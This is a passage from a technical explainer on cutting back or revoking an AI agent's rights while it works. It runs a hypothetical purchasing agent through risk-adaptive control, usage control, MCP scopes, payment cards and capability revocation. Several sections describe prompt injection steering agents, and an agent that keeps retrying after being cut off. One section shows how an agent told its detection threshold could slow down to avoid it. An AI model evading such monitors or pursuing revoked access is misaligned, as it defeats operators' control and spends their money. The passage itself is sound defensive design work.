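*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper on the same model, divides each decision into seven steps. Applied to one of the purchasing agent's $50 payments, they would run roughly like this:

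1. Software estimates the risk of the payment from who is asking, what equipment they use and the conditions around them.
2. It compares the estimate with the level of risk that the policy accepts for payments.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the payment goes through, unless the policy also requires proof of need.
4. If the risk is too high, the software checks whether the policy lets need override that kind of risk. If not, it refuses the payment.
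5. Where need matters, the software or a person assesses it. A production line may have stopped for want of this part.
6. The software compares the need with what the policy demands, then allows or refuses the payment.
7. It records the decision and the reasons, to improve later ones.

The same payment can succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon, even if the agent's credential hasn't changed. For example, an attack on the company's network could lower the level of risk that the policy accepts.

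Risk-adaptive access control needs changes before it suits an agent. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* lists the strength of the sign-in method, the security of the connection and the user's location as typical measures of risk. An agent that runs in one data center with one key scores the same on all of these the whole time, even while it orders the wrong parts. Evidence of need is also easy to fake. If the system accepts the agent's own claim that a purchase is urgent, a hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's catalogue could make the agent claim it. The evidence should come from something the agent can't edit, such as the production schedule.

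Few organizations adopted the approach. Its designers didn't expect a full implementation before 2016, partly because nobody knew how to calculate risk consistently and fast enough. Du and colleagues suggest that conventional controls also worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear consequences. They argue that these controls aren't enough for agents, which can do harm through a long series of actions that are each permitted.

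### Checking a right while it is in use

The other idea, *usage control*, concerns when to check. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) added decisions during use to the usual one before access begins. In this model, UCON for short, each decision can depend on authorizations (facts about the requester and the thing requested), obligations (something a person must do) and conditions (the state of the surroundings). The purchasing-agent examples below are hypothetical.

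| Factor | Decision before use | Decision during use |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The agent has enough budget left for this order | The manager's account is still active |
| Obligation | The manager has accepted the supplier's terms | The manager confirms the job every 30 minutes |
| Condition | The office is open | The company's network is not under attack |

Park and Sandhu write the two decisions about authorization as short formulas:

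- Before use: allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)
- During use: stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the agent, o is the payment account, r is the right to pay, and ATT stands for the attributes of each. The agent must pass the first check, preA, to get access, but another rule can still refuse the payment. Failing the ongoing check, onA, is enough by itself to end access, so its arrow points the other way.

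Attributes can also change as a result of use. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a customer with prepaid credit may open an item only if the credit covers its price, and the system then subtracts the price. A $1,000 credit would stop the purchasing agent after 20 purchases, or five minutes. In the running example, the manager first notices the problem at that point, three minutes before the order to revoke. A spending limit works without anyone detecting a problem, but it also stops a well-behaved agent after five minutes.

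Whether a check counts as "before" or "during" depends on what the system treats as one use. A fresh check before each payment protects the account well if every payment is a separate use. But if the agent makes 360 writes over a database connection that stays open for an hour, and the server checks only when the connection opens, a single decision covers them all. Park and Sandhu noted in 2004 that systems rarely performed ongoing checks. Their model leaves it to engineers to obtain current, trustworthy attributes, so the delays that affect revocation also affect these checks.

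*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) extends usage control to agents by tying authority to evidence that the agent can handle it. Genuine evidence, such as test results, can stop applying when conditions move outside those tested. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become volatile, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might lower its limits, require human approval or restrict it to recommendations, and restore its authority when new evidence supports that. Similarly, if an operator had tested the purchasing agent only on catalogues priced in dollars, a supplier's switch to euros would be a reason to reduce its authority before anything went wrong. Shajari tested a prototype only on simulated trading, which shows that software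 can apply such rules but not how much harm they would prevent.

### Facts and estimates

Several kinds of event can bear on an agent's access, and they differ in how certain the operator can be about them.

| Signal | Fact or estimate? | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables the user's account | Fact | The manager leaves the company |
| The task ends | Fact, if something records it | Someone closes the repair order that needed the parts |
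| The agent reaches a limit | Fact | It has spent its $1,000 |
| The agent itself changes | Fact | The operator switches it to a new model or adds a tool |
| The data becomes more sensitive | Fact if the files carry labels, otherwise an estimate | It opens a file of suppliers' bank details |
| Behavior departs from the task | Estimate | It buys parts that the repair doesn't seem to need |
| A person intervenes | Fact that someone gave the order, though the reason may be a guess | The manager orders a stop |

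The entry about changes to the agent is based on *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which lists new models, memory, delegation and task phases as reasons to check whether an old authorization still holds. Zhou and Zhang add changes in the outside world, such as a supplier changing its contact, so that a queued message would go to the wrong person.

An operator can let software act automatically on most facts, such as the closure of the manager's account, because the system is unlikely to be mistaken about them. Estimates need more care. Shajari treats drift detectors, behavior monitors and measures of a model's uncertainty as evidence for a decision, and warns against using them as the decision itself.

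RATION, a system by Du and colleagues, applies this distinction to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Before a task starts, a language model extracts the limits stated in the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer." It also assigns the task to a category, which has a list of tools that similar tasks have used. During the task, software that doesn't use a language model blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool.

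RATION handles unusual behavior more gently. It counts the agent's tool calls, its write or execute calls, and the text it processes. If a count passes the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed under, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly.

Du and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated attacks. On the hardest set, the system cut the share of successful attacks on agents built on GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agents also completed slightly more of their users' tasks while under attack, 69.1%, up from 65.7%.

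Most of the protection came from the firm rules. In the AgentDyn tests, with agents built on the older GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defense. The limits in the user's request cut that to 9.1%, and the list of tools cut it to 5.9%. The behavior thresholds cut it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In a telecommunications test, the thresholds prevented no further attacks. The firm rules also depend on a language model reading the user's request correctly. If it reads "$200" as "$20," the software will strictly enforce the wrong amount.

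A threshold at the 95th percentile will flag about one harmless run in 20. With three counts, each with its own threshold, between 5% and 15% of harmless runs will exceed at least one. That is tolerable if the software only prompts the agent to think again, but not if it revokes access each time. The milder response also lets a persistent attacker do more before being flagged again, because the threshold rises to about five times its original level after four interventions on the same count.

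### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them go wrong. A detector that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

The proportion of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare bad sessions are. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% while still catching as many bad sessions.

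Checking individual actions makes false alarms more likely. If a purchasing agent makes 240 legitimate purchases an hour and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, independently of one another, the agent has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm within the hour. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a detector that wrongly flags only about one purchase in 24,000.

The company's response to an alarm should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The table assumes that all the flagged sessions belong to purchasing agents and that a person takes ten minutes to review each alarm.

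| Response to an alarm | Effect on the 100 good sessions | Effect on the 9 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all access | 4,000 purchases and 6,000 writes wait, and someone must restart 100 jobs | No more purchases or writes |
| Remove spending only | 4,000 purchases wait, while the writes continue | No more purchases, but 540 more writes |
| Hold the next purchase for approval | The agents wait, then resume where they stopped | No more purchases or writes, unless the reviewer approves by mistake |

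A full cut can still be worthwhile. If each bad session would otherwise run for an hour, stopping nine of them at the start saves $108,000. The company comes out ahead as long as a wrongly stopped job costs it less than about $1,080. If the managers would have stopped the bad sessions themselves after eight minutes, the saving is only $14,400, and the break-even cost falls to $144. Sorting out a half-finished job could easily cost more than that. If each one took half an hour of staff time, 100 wrongly stopped jobs a day would take 50 hours.

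Removing only the right to spend is the better response when spending is the main danger and the database writes are easy to correct. It does not stop the agent from deleting records. It also requires a system that can revoke one right without the others, which is harder than it sounds.

Asking for approval does the least harm per mistake but takes the most attention. At five minutes each, 109 alarms take about nine hours a day, slightly more than one full-time job. The reviewer will also see 11 false alarms for every real one, and may start approving them out of habit. If the reviewer wrongly approved a third of the real alarms, the company would stop only six of the ten bad sessions.

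A sensible policy can combine these responses, so that an estimate triggers a hold or a reduction in rights, while a fact, such as a payment to an unapproved supplier, triggers the full cut.

### Why restoring access needs a different threshold

A risk score tends to fluctuate. Suppose software removes an agent's spending rights whenever its score is above 80 out of 100 and restores them when it is below. If the score runs 78, 82, 79, 83, 77, 81 over six minutes, the rights change five times. Engineers avoid this by using two thresholds. The software might remove the rights at 80 and restore them only after the score has stayed below 50 for ten minutes. CAEP's `risk-level-change` event allows the same arrangement, with the software removing rights when the risk level is high and restoring them when it is low.

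The lower threshold must be a score that good sessions reach. If a healthy purchasing agent normally scores about 60 and the threshold is below that, a single spike would remove its spending rights until a person restored them.

A falling score after a cut is also weak evidence that the problem is gone, because an agent that can't spend can't make suspicious purchases. If the software then restores the agent's rights automatically, the wrong purchases may resume. Shajari's scheme restores authority only when new evidence justifies it, and never above the ceiling that the person in charge has set. For the purchasing agent, that evidence could be a corrected parts list or the manager's confirmation.

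### Permission that outlives its purpose

Some of the most useful triggers, such as the end of a task, involve no suspicion of the agent. For example, a manager might approve a purchasing agent's access to get parts for one repair. If the repair finishes at 11 a.m. and the access lasts until evening, the agent keeps it for seven or more hours longer than necessary.

The security organization OWASP calls a closely related problem "workflow authorization drift." In the example Shajari recounts, a procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then drops, and the purchase proceeds on the earlier token. OWASP recommends rechecking authorization before each action and restricting permissions to one task and a limited time.

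Agent software can also stretch an approval beyond what the user meant. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) analyzes the source code of eight agents in real use, which turn a person's specific approval into a reusable rule. In one example, a user approves a single `chmod` command, which changes who may use a file, and the software stores a rule that keeps only the command's name. A later `chmod` on a different file, for a different job, could then run without asking the user. An operator who wants approvals to end with the task has to delete these stored rules as well as revoke the tokens.

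Asking the user for approval more often gives them more chances to notice that the task has changed, and limits how long a mistaken approval lasts. But people tire of the questions and can end up giving broad, lasting approvals. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), repeated prompts lead users to click "Allow" by reflex or to grant blanket permissions that go further than they intended.

A purchasing agent that needed approval for every payment would send its manager 1,920 requests in an eight-hour day. Software can provide most of the benefit of frequent re-authorization by checking before each payment that the repair order is open, the account is active and the budget has money left. The manager then needs to answer only when a payment falls outside the original approval. If that happened with one payment in 100, the manager would get about 19 requests a day.

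It also helps if the user approves something narrower than a whole tool. Conleash, the system proposed in *Options, Not Clicks*, offers choices with boundaries, such as which files an agent may attach to an email and who may receive them. If the agent tries to go outside those boundaries, Conleash prompts the user again. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent approval would be "this supplier, up to $500, for this repair."

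### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

A breach disclosed in April 2026 shows the danger of a broad approval that nobody knows to revoke. In June 2025, Context.ai launched a product that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), granted "Allow All" permissions. An intruder stole the OAuth token that carried the permission, so the breach did not come from anything the agents did.

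Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence:

1. In about February 2026, password-stealing software infected the computer of a Context.ai employee.
2. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's cloud systems and copied users' OAuth tokens. One of them opened the Vercel employee's Google account.
3. In March and April, the attacker moved from that account into Vercel's internal systems and began reading customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.
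4. On April 10, a Vercel customer received a warning from OpenAI about a leaked key. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This rests on one person's public post.
5. On April 19, Vercel disclosed the breach.

Vercel (2026) confirms that the attacker got in through Context.ai and the employee's account, and says the attacker read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. Its bulletin gives no date for the start of the intrusion. Trend Micro first estimated that the attacker had gone unnoticed for 22 months, then corrected this to about two. Those two months run from the first infection to the public disclosure, so the stolen token was probably in use for less time. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16.

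Faster revocation would have made almost no difference to an exposure of two months. The median revocation delay for a deleted Google API key is sixteen minutes, about 0.02% of that time.

Better triggers might have helped. Hudson Rock had held the employee's stolen credentials for more than a month, according to its report *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), which argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. Hudson Rock sells this kind of warning, and the link between the infection and the breach is its own inference, though a strong one.

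Context.ai also had two reasons to cancel tokens in March. It knew that an intruder had entered its systems, and it was closing the product that the tokens served. It hired investigators, informed one affected customer and shut the servers down, but shutting down servers doesn't cancel copied tokens. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. A rule that cancelled every token when the product closed would have needed no detector and caused no false alarms, because users no longer needed the tokens. The cancellation might still have come too late, because the attacker may already have moved from the employee's Google account into Vercel's own systems.

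## Can an agent lose its write or spending rights and keep working?

An agent can keep working without its spending rights if a server or gateway rejects its payments but still accepts its other calls. If the alarm turns out to be false, removing only its spending rights also does less harm than cutting off all access. This is easy for the purchasing agent because it uses separate servers, but many agents use one server for several kinds of work. If a single server handled both orders and payments, and the agent's token had the scope `orders:write payments:create`, the manager would have to remove `payments:create` from the token's scope while the agent was using it.

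### Why scopes make a downgrade awkward

The authorization server fixes a token's scope when it issues the token. In a self-contained token, the scope is part of the signed text, so deleting `payments:create` would invalidate the signature. The authorization server can issue a second, narrower token, but an agent that still holds the first can use it to make payments until it expires.

Reference tokens are easier to downgrade. The resource server gets their scope through introspection, so the authorization server can remove scopes from its own record and return the shorter list in its next reply.

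Some services offer no partial revocation. In *External auth granular revoking*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, a developer describes an app with separate connections to Google Drive and Google Sheets. When a user revoked the Drive connection, Google removed all of the app's scopes. Atlassian still listed the Sheets connection, but every request through it failed until the user revoked everything and connected both again.

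### Four ways to remove one right

The operator can have the authorization server issue narrower tokens. Hardt allows the server to grant fewer rights than a client requests, so this doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The agent can keep using its old rights until the old token expires. The CAEP event for changed token claims could notify the payment server of the change before then, if both sides support it.

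Another option is to leave the token unchanged and have the server check each action with a policy service, through an interface such as AuthZEN's. Changing one rule then stops the agent's next payment while its database writes continue.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can refuse the calls instead. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the version of MCP released on July 28 requires each HTTP request to include its method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can block `create_payment` without reading the rest of the message. It also defines an error for headers that don't match the message, since a client could otherwise label a payment as a catalogue search.

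A tool's name doesn't always show what a call will do. For example, `run_query` might read a table or delete it. MCP now lets tool designers copy chosen parameters into headers, so a designer could add a header that shows whether a call reads or writes. Otherwise the gateway has to inspect the query. The gateway also has no effect on calls that reach the tool by another route.

The remaining method is to remove the tool from the list the model chooses from, which the host program fetches from the MCP server. A model that doesn't see `create_payment` will rarely try to call it, so the agent avoids repeated refusals. But this is a poor safeguard by itself because the host program may be using an old list.

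Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) sets out how long that can last. The server gives the list a time to live, and the client may reuse its copy for that period. If the client later fails to fetch a new list, it may keep using the old one. The server can send a change notice that makes the copy stale at once, but only clients subscribed to these notices receive them.

Clients may also ignore the notices. In a thread titled *MCP* on the forum for Cursor, a coding tool, a user reports that a server added a tool during a session and sent the notice, but the tool didn't appear until the user restarted the session. The user reports the same behavior in Claude Code. A removed tool would presumably stay visible for the same reason. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that the official Python software marks every list as immediately stale by default, which helps only if the client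 acts on the hint.

If a server marks its tool list as public, a gateway may also give the same copy to every user, including an agent that should see a shorter list. Lists can differ between users, but since July they no longer vary by connection, so a server can't hide a tool from one session and show it to another under the same account. For these reasons, the Model Context Protocol requires servers to control access to each tool, whatever the list contains.

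### PORTICO: rights that end with a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that deals with access an agent needs during one subtask and still has after the subtask ends. It sits between the model and the tools and checks every call. When a right is withdrawn, PORTICO both hides it and enforces its removal.

It works from a *task contract*, which the operator fixes before the task starts. The contract lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each later grant, and what it may never do. One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a task to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` over to `src/serialization.py`:

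1. At the start, the agent can use the first file, its test file and the test command.
2. The agent asks to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids them, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates a grant. The request doesn't open the file, but the agent's next menu of tools includes new *handles* for it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
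5. The tests pass, which closes the grant. PORTICO removes the handles from the next menu and leaves the agent's access to the first file unchanged.
6. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

A handle is a meaningless string to the agent. PORTICO's records tie it to one task, one resource, one kind of effect (such as writing) and one *epoch*, the period during which the grant is open. Closing the grant ends the epoch, so a copied or remembered handle no longer works. The agent still knows the file's name but can't use it to act on the file.

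The rule for each call is short. PORTICO allows it only if

no global ban applies ∧ the current phase permits it ∧ (it is among the initial rights ∨ an open grant covers it).

Closing a grant changes only the last condition. The initial rights still satisfy the rule, so the agent can continue the rest of its work.

A grant closes when PORTICO's own test run succeeds, when the surrounding workflow moves on, or when an authenticated person revokes it. If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask or needs the file again, PORTICO logs the statement but doesn't change the agent's access. Reopening access requires a new trusted event, and the new grant comes with new handles.

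A contract for the purchasing agent could let it read the catalogue and write orders from the start, but require it to request payment rights for each repair. Closing the repair order would then end the agent's right to spend while leaving it able to update its records.

### What the PORTICO tests found

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the agent the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the comparison system allowed all ten. Both systems completed the task every time.

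The same difference appeared with more harmful actions. In six scripted cases, an old handle led to a forbidden write every time under the comparison system and never under PORTICO. Six further cases used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model with downloadable weights. After the model had used a handle properly once, a hostile instruction told it to reuse the handle for a file change, a change to the version-control system or a network request. The forbidden action again went through in all six cases under the comparison system and in none under PORTICO.

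These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how often agents misuse old rights. The comparison system was bound to accept old handles because it had no way to close them. The numbers are also small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one scenario as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs. Agents with a fixed list of permitted tools completed 180, but in some of those runs they strayed outside the task's limits. When the agents had only their initial rights and could not request more, their success rate fell to 21%.

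In the main test, on real software projects, agents completed all 14 tasks under every system. In supplementary tests, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases under PORTICO and in all 42 when grants never closed. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that didn't request a new grant. A purchasing agent would fail in the same way if its payment right ended when the first of two deliveries arrived.

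Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO, which hides closed rights from the agent's menu, with a version that showed a broad menu but applied the same rules to each call. Neither let a forbidden action through. PORTICO had to block fewer attempts in one set of tests (67 against 84) and more in another (48 against 39). The protection comes from checking each call, and the shorter menu may or may not save the agent some wasted effort.

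PORTICO depends on several assumptions:

- Every call has to pass through it.
- Its catalogue has to classify each call correctly, which is hard for shell commands because one line can touch many files.
- The contract has to be right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the forbidden notes to a contract, PORTICO allowed them.
- The test system handled one request at a time. With several at once, the software must check the handle again just before the action, or a call that it approved a moment earlier will still go through after closure.

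The tests covered coding, and Santos-Grueiro lists databases, browsers and connections to online business software among the areas still untested. Payments would need their own catalogue of effects.

### How a downgrade comes undone

MCP's authorization rules can reverse a downgrade because they were designed for a growing set of permissions. Under the official text of July 28, 2026, a refusal for lack of scope should carry the error `insufficient_scope` and the names of the scopes that the call needs. A client acting for a user should then request those scopes, as the purchasing agent did after losing its payment scope. A client acting on its own behalf may request them or give up.

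The new request also repeats every scope that the client has *requested* before. Model Context Protocol includes this rule so that a client doesn't lose one permission when it gains another. Tabata counts the rule among the clarifications made for long-running agents. But a downgrade doesn't shorten the client's list of past requests, so after an unrelated refusal, the client's new request can restore the right that the operator removed.

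Suppose the manager removes the agent's `payments:create` scope on the server that handles both orders and payments. The agent keeps writing orders and later calls a tool that needs a new scope, `orders:archive`. Its client then requests all three scopes, including `payments:create`, although the agent hasn't tried to buy anything since the downgrade. If the manager approves the request so the agent can archive orders, the agent can spend again.

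Clients handle this differently. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a Cursor user complains of having to log out and start again because the program offered no way to approve extra scopes during a session. In Cursor, then, a downgrade would last until the next login. Under the MCP rules, clients should retry only a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent. But the client is the wrong place to enforce a downgrade, since the operator may be downgrading the agent because it has gone wrong.

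The authorization server therefore has to refuse the request. It needs a record of the new, lower ceiling and has to apply it in three places:

- *At renewal.* Under Hardt's rules, a renewal request that doesn't mention scope counts as a request for everything the owner first granted. A replacement refresh token must also have the same scope as the old one. A narrower access token obtained at one renewal can thus give way to a full one at the next.
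- *At a new request.* Hardt advises servers against granting repeated requests automatically, unless they authenticate the client or otherwise confirm that the request comes from the original one. The purchasing agent *is* the original client, so it passes that test. The operator should delete the stored consent as well.
- *On the approval page.* If the manager can restore the payment scope with the same click that allows archiving, the page should at least show that an operator removed it earlier.

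Products have differed on whether a reduced scope lasts through later token renewals. In *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a 2024 discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, one participant said that Curity keeps the reduced scope for later tokens. Another replied that the scope could still return to its original level, and that the standard was clear regardless of what one vendor did. An operator should test the second renewal after a downgrade, because the first may look correct.

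The server can avoid much of this trouble by checking current policy. If the token still contains `payments:create` and the server refuses because of a policy change, the agent isn't missing a scope, so the server can refuse without the `insufficient_scope` error. The client then has no reason to request more scopes. An operator can change the policy first, because that is faster, and later reduce the maximum scopes the authorization server will grant.

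A fault in another control can also undo a downgrade. Equals Money, a payments company, reported that from January 8, 2026, its system switched off a card's spending limits whenever someone suspended the card. The company removed the faulty change, restored the limits and checked the affected cards for overspending. Anyone who lifted a suspension before the fix could have put a card back into use with no limit, so an operator who restores an agent's spending should check that the old limits are back too.

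### What cancelling a card or mandate stops

A payment passes through several stages, and cancelling the agent's means of payment affects only some of them. The agent might hold a *card token*, a substitute number that stands for a card, or rely on a *mandate*, a recorded permission to charge an account. The last column below shows the effect of cancelling a card under one card system's rules, which come from *Issuing authorizations*, a guide for companies that issue cards through the payments firm Stripe. Revoking a card token or mandate should have the same effect if the issuer checks the token or mandate when approving each purchase.

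| Stage | What happens to the $50 | Effect of cancelling beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The card's issuer approves the purchase and puts the money on hold | The issuer declines the purchase |
| Capture | The supplier claims the money, often when it ships the goods | None, if the issuer had already approved the purchase |
| Settlement | The money moves to the supplier's bank | None |
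| Refund | The supplier sends the money back | Usually none, since a cancelled card can still receive refunds |

"Authorization" here means approval of one purchase, not OAuth authorization. Stripe says that captures on approved purchases always succeed. When the manager gives the order at 9:08, the agent has made 32 purchases worth $1,600. Cancelling the card stops the next purchase but doesn't recover any of that money. The manager has to ask the suppliers to void the purchases they haven't captured and refund the rest. If a supplier never captures a payment, Stripe eventually releases the hold, but the supplier may still be able to capture the payment afterward.

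Expiry also works differently for cards and access tokens. Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, so if the agent signed up for a monthly subscription, the charges continue until someone cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder. Making the card inactive is better for a temporary downgrade because the operator can reactivate it, whereas cancelling it is permanent.

Stripe can also send each purchase to the company's own server for approval, so the company can check every payment against its policy. If the server doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe follows a setting that the company chose in advance. For an agent, that setting should be to decline. In some setups, the card network can approve a purchase itself if Stripe doesn't respond in time, and the supplier may then collect the money even though Stripe declined.

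An agent that loses its spending rights may still be able to spend through its other rights. If the accounts department's software automatically pays every order in the database, an agent that has lost its card can still spend money by writing orders. The manager needs to know which records trigger payments before leaving the agent with write access.

### The budget race

A spending limit is a kind of downgrade set in advance, since the agent loses the right to spend once it reaches the limit. The limit can fail when several servers enforce it at once.

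Suppose 40 purchasing agents share a budget with $400 left. They pay through five gateways, each serving eight agents and holding a cached copy of the balance. All 40 agents submit a $50 purchase at the same moment. Each gateway checks its eight purchases against its cached balance and approves them because they total exactly $400. The company has now spent $2,000, although every gateway applied the limit correctly. In general, n gateways with the same stale balance R can approve up to n × R.

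Real spending limits have a similar weakness. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, Stripe totals spending on a best-effort basis, and a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear. If one purchasing agent could spend $100 in that time, ten agents sharing a limit could spend $1,000. Tips and fees that a seller adds later can also push the total over the limit.

The remedy is one ledger that sets money aside before any gateway approves a purchase:

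1. The gateway asks the ledger to reserve $50.
2. The ledger subtracts $50 from the available balance *only if* at least $50 is there. It performs the check and the subtraction as a single step, so no other request can come between them.
3. If the reservation succeeds, the gateway sends the payment. Otherwise it refuses the purchase.
4. When the supplier captures the money, the ledger records it as spent. If the issuer declines the payment or the supplier voids it, the ledger returns the $50 to the available balance.

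The available balance always equals the budget minus the money spent or reserved. When the 40 requests arrive, the ledger handles them one at a time, accepting the first eight and refusing the other 32, regardless of which gateway they came through.

If a payment times out, the ledger should keep the reservation until someone confirms whether the payment went through. This can tie up money for a while, but releasing the reservation too early would allow a $50 payment to go out twice.

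The ledger also makes a spending downgrade simple. The manager sets the available balance to zero, and no gateway can reserve anything more. Purchases that already have a reservation may still complete, so the downgrade can't stop a purchase that is past step 2.

The drawback is that a ledger outage stops all spending. A company could instead divide the money among the gateways in advance. With $80 each, the five gateways could never exceed a total of $400, and none would need to consult a central record. But each could approve only one $50 purchase and would have $30 left over, so the agents could spend just $250. The manager would also have to contact all five gateways to stop the spending.

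### What to tell the agent after a refusal

A refusal reaches the model as text, and the wording affects what the model does next. "Payment failed" looks like a temporary fault, so the model might reasonably try again or look for another way to pay. Stripe's reason codes are more useful because they distinguish problems that need different actions. `insufficient_funds` means someone can add money, `card_inactive` means someone can reactivate the card, and `card_canceled` means only a new card will help.

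For the purchasing agent, the message might read: "Payments are off for this job. Retrying will not help. You can still read the catalogue and update orders you created. Mark unpaid orders as on hold and list them in your report." This message identifies the lost right, rules out a retry, and gives the agent useful work it can do with its remaining rights.

The message shouldn't disclose how the operator detected the problem. If a hostile instruction is steering the agent, the agent could respond to "blocked for making more than 20 purchases in five minutes" by slowing down to avoid detection. The operator also can't count on the agent to obey the message. In Deochake's test, an agent under a hostile instruction kept trying after the server had cut it off. The host program should therefore stop repeated attempts, and the payment server should reject any that get through.

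If the operator wants a person to decide, the server can use the July version of MCP to return an `input_required` reply that lists what else it needs. The client collects the answer and resends the original request with it. The server should confirm that the approval came from the manager, because an agent could write a convincing answer itself. For a definite downgrade, an ordinary refusal is better, because an agent that receives `input_required` may wait for an approval that nobody intends to give.

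An agent may lose its spending rights after recording an order but before paying for it. Whether this leaves a misleading record depends mostly on how the company designed its records. If the agent marks each order "placed" before paying, the unpaid order looks complete, and the warehouse may wait for parts that no supplier is sending. If the order instead stays a "draft" until payment, other software can safely ignore it. The agent doesn't have to clean anything up, so this design protects the records even if the agent has crashed or is misbehaving.

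A cooperative agent can tidy up its work if it briefly keeps some write access. The manager could remove spending rights at once, let the agent change the status of its own orders for five more minutes, and then make it read-only. At six writes a minute, that allows at most 30 more writes, each limited to a status field. The agent should label an order "unknown" if its payment timed out, because the money may already have moved. If the writes themselves caused the alarm, the manager should remove write access immediately and have a separate program sort out the drafts.

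## What happens to authority the agent has already passed on?

Removing the purchasing agent's spending rights stops the purchases it makes itself, but may not stop those it has delegated to other agents. Suppose the agent started two helper agents at 9:05, one per supplier, and gave each a way to pay. Each helper makes two $50 purchases and three database writes a minute, so the total is the same as before. At 9:08 the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's authority. Whether the helpers stop depends on how the agent passed that authority on.

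### A right that anyone can copy

Computer scientists ran into this problem more than fifty years ago, in operating systems built on *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable reference that by itself gives its holder a right. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) describes systems in which a program could freely copy its capabilities and pass them to other programs.

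Suppose program A gives program B a capability to read and change a file. If A later trusts B less, it can send a weaker capability to replace the original, but B can keep both. B may also have given copies to programs that A doesn't know about. A has no list of holders, so it can't find them all to revoke the right.

Redell went through the obvious remedies and found a flaw in each:

- The system could search B's memory and weaken every copy. B would have to stop during the search, or the copies could move, and any copies outside B would escape.
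- The system could mark a capability as uncopyable. B could then no longer pass it to a program that B calls, which makes it nearly useless.
- The file's owner could change the file's internal identifier. That cancels every capability for the file at once, including those of programs that did nothing wrong.

Operators still use the last remedy when they replace an API key that several programs share.

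### A forwarder that the giver can switch off

The classic answer is to hand out access to a go-between. Redell called it a caretaker: a program that sits between the resource and its users. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe a version with two linked parts, a forwarder F and a switch R. For the purchasing agent it would work like this:

1. The agent creates F and R. F passes any message through R to the payment function.
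2. The agent gives F to the helper and keeps R.
3. The helper sends its payments to F as if F were the payment function.
4. To end the helper's access, the agent tells R to stop. R drops its link to the payment function, and F no longer leads anywhere.

If the helper has given F to another program, that program loses access too, because every copy of F depends on the same R. The giver no longer needs a list of who holds F.

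Redell pointed out several drawbacks. Each use takes an extra call, which slows access considerably when the resource is a piece of memory but adds negligible delay when it is a payment over a network. The helper may also notice that calling a caretaker is a different operation from using the resource directly. A single caretaker serving both helpers would have to tell them apart and keep separate rules for each, so it is simpler to create one per helper. The agent can then switch off either without affecting the other.

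Miller and colleagues dispute what they call the Irrevocability Myth, the belief that capability systems can't revoke access. They concede that the helper keeps F forever, but F is useless once R stops forwarding requests.

They also explain that the myth is true in one popular picture, where capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and that open the lock directly, with nothing between key and lock that could be switched off. Miller and colleagues place signed certificates close to this picture, since a holder can give copies to anyone. A self-contained access token is similar if it works for anyone who presents it. In the running example, however, the payment tool's server is already a forwarder, because it pays with its own credential.

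Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list thread named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each supposed limit with an extension to the basic model. The complaint matters in practice because someone has to set up the forwarder before handing over the right. An agent that gives its helper a raw payment token can't add a revocation switch afterwards. If the purchasing agent itself has gone wrong, the manager needs to hold the switch, R.

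### Recursive revocation in databases

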